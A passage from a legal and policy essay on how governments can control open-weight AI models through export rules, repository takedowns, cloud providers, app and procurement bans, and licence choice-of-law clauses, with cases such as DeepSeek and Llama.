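The United States could also use its position as a home state, but it has largely not restricted published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The rule expressly excluded models with published weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

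The older US export regulations generally don't cover technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on without restriction, so an American developer that publishes its weights for everyone doesn't normally need an export licence. A model available only to approved users, or under a licence that limits who may receive copies, is less likely to qualify for this exclusion. Congress or the Commerce Department could change the rules for future releases.

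An earlier export dispute suggests that such a change would have little effect on weights already published. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread abroad. The US government, which treated strong encryption as a munition, investigated him for about three years. By the time it dropped the case in 1996 without charging him, people all over the world were using the program.

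A government has much more control over a hosted model than over published weights. Anthropic initially restricted its Mythos model to a select group of American organisations because it could find and exploit security flaws, and later released a less capable version to the public. Webster writes that even this did not prevent "a somewhat confused US effort to control access". A company that hosts its model can carry out a government order by closing accounts or refusing customers from certain countries. Meta could not use either measure to stop people who already have copies of Llama 4 from running it.

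### Repositories, cloud companies and local hosts

Once a model is public, the repository is the easiest place for a government to intervene. An American court could order Hugging Face to remove a model, but that wouldn't stop people determined to share it. In March 2023 somebody posted a link on 4chan to the weights of Meta's first Llama model, which Meta had given only to approved researchers. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but people kept passing them on.

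A government can also block a foreign repository. China has blocked Hugging Face since 2023, though Chinese developers still publish models there for foreign users. People in China can use Alibaba's repository, ModelScope, or unofficial mirrors. A block therefore works best if the government also controls the alternatives.

Governments can also enforce their law against cloud companies and inference providers (businesses that run models for paying customers). A government can order the providers in its territory to stop offering a model, add a filter or keep records, even years after release. These orders affect most users of the most capable models, because running such models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware, as Webster notes, and most users have to rent access. A government has much less control over a model with 27 billion parameters, which a hobbyist can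 run in compressed form on one good computer.

The rented servers may also be in another country. Thailand can give orders to a provider in Bangkok, but it can only try to block a German provider's website or ask the provider to cooperate. The German provider might agree if it had many Thai customers and could add a filter just for them.

Local deployers are the easiest to regulate. A bank in Bangkok that builds an assistant on Chinese weights has a Thai licence, Thai staff and Thai accounts. The government can tell the bank to block insults to the king, and the bank can do so without asking the developer. A user running the model at home is harder to find. If she uses it to write an illegal leaflet, the police may learn of it only when she hands it out.

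Governments can get restrictions added to a model more easily than they can get them removed. Local companies will usually add restrictions when a government wants them, but ordering a German host to provide an unrestricted answer about Taiwan doesn't remove the slant from the model's weights.

### Bans on apps and bans on models

Importing countries have mostly acted against DeepSeek's app and website. Data protection authorities objected that these send users' information to China, which doesn't happen when a German company runs the weights on its own servers. Other governments have kept DeepSeek's products off official systems for security reasons.

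| Government | Measure | Does it affect the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | No |
| Australia, February 2025 | Federal agencies had to remove DeepSeek products, apps and web services from their systems | Possibly, but only on government systems |
| South Korea, February 2025 | DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app for about two months after the privacy regulator intervened | No |
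| Germany, June 2025 | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful | No |
| Czech Republic, July 2025 | The cybersecurity agency warned against DeepSeek's services, and the government banned them from state administration | The warning exempted open models run locally without contact with DeepSeek's servers |
| United States, December 2025 | Congress told the Defense Department to keep out AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it | Yes, but only for the department and its contractors |

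The Italian case shows why a government might prefer to deal with app stores. DeepSeek's companies told the authority that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them, but the app still disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

Procurement bans avoid the problem of jurisdiction because a government can decide what runs on its own computers. They can cover a model regardless of its origin or host. But they don't protect the general public, and they are hard to apply to derivative models. Arete-27B, for example, is an American company's retrained version of a Chinese model, so an official checking a list of banned developers might not know whether the ban covers it.

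American politicians have proposed going further. In June 2025 members of both parties introduced the No Adversarial AI Act, which would generally bar federal agencies from using AI from countries such as China and Russia. Senator Josh Hawley had introduced a much broader bill that January to prohibit imports of Chinese AI technology. It would probably cover private downloads of Chinese weights, and people who broke the ban could face criminal penalties.

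A US import ban based on a model's politics would face a serious constitutional obstacle. In *Lamont v Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it in writing. A ban based on security would have a better chance. In January 2025 the Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market, mainly because of the data TikTok collected about Americans. Weights running on an American computer don't send data to China by themselves, so the government would need a different security argument, such as the risk that a model puts hidden flaws in the code it writes.

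### Licences that choose a law or a court

A developer can specify in its licence which law applies. Meta's Llama 4 licence specifies California law and California courts. Tencent chose Hong Kong for HunyuanImage 3.0. DeepSeek's original licence for V3 specified Chinese law and the courts of its home city, Hangzhou. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, which many open-weight developers use, don't specify any country's law or courts.

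These clauses cover disputes between the developer and people who accept the licence. They don't make Article 4 of China's Interim Measures part of German law or excuse a German host from following the EU's AI Act. EU law also limits how far a business can use them to deprive consumers of the protection they have at home.

A developer could still try to use a licence against a foreign company. Suppose a Chinese licence prohibited users from removing the model's political restrictions, and the German host retrained the model to discuss Taiwan. The developer could sue in Hangzhou and would probably win. To collect money in Germany, it would need a German court to recognise the judgment. The court would refuse if recognition would clearly violate basic principles of German law, which include freedom of expression, or if Chinese courts wouldn't normally recognise a similar German judgment.

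The developer would also have to show that the host had accepted the licence, which is difficult if the host got its copy from somebody else. If the host had not accepted it, the developer might rely on copyright, but copyright may not protect weights, because a program sets them during training rather than a human author.

A complaint to the repository would be cheaper. Under American copyright law, a website can avoid liability for its users' uploads if it promptly removes material after a valid notice from someone claiming the copyright. Hugging Face might therefore take down the German host's retrained model before any court had ruled on the claim. Someone could contest the notice, but the model might be unavailable in the meantime.

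Enforcing a model's restrictions through its licence would work only if the licence limits changes. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which, like Apache 2.0, lets anyone modify the model, so a host can remove R1's political restrictions without breaching the licence.
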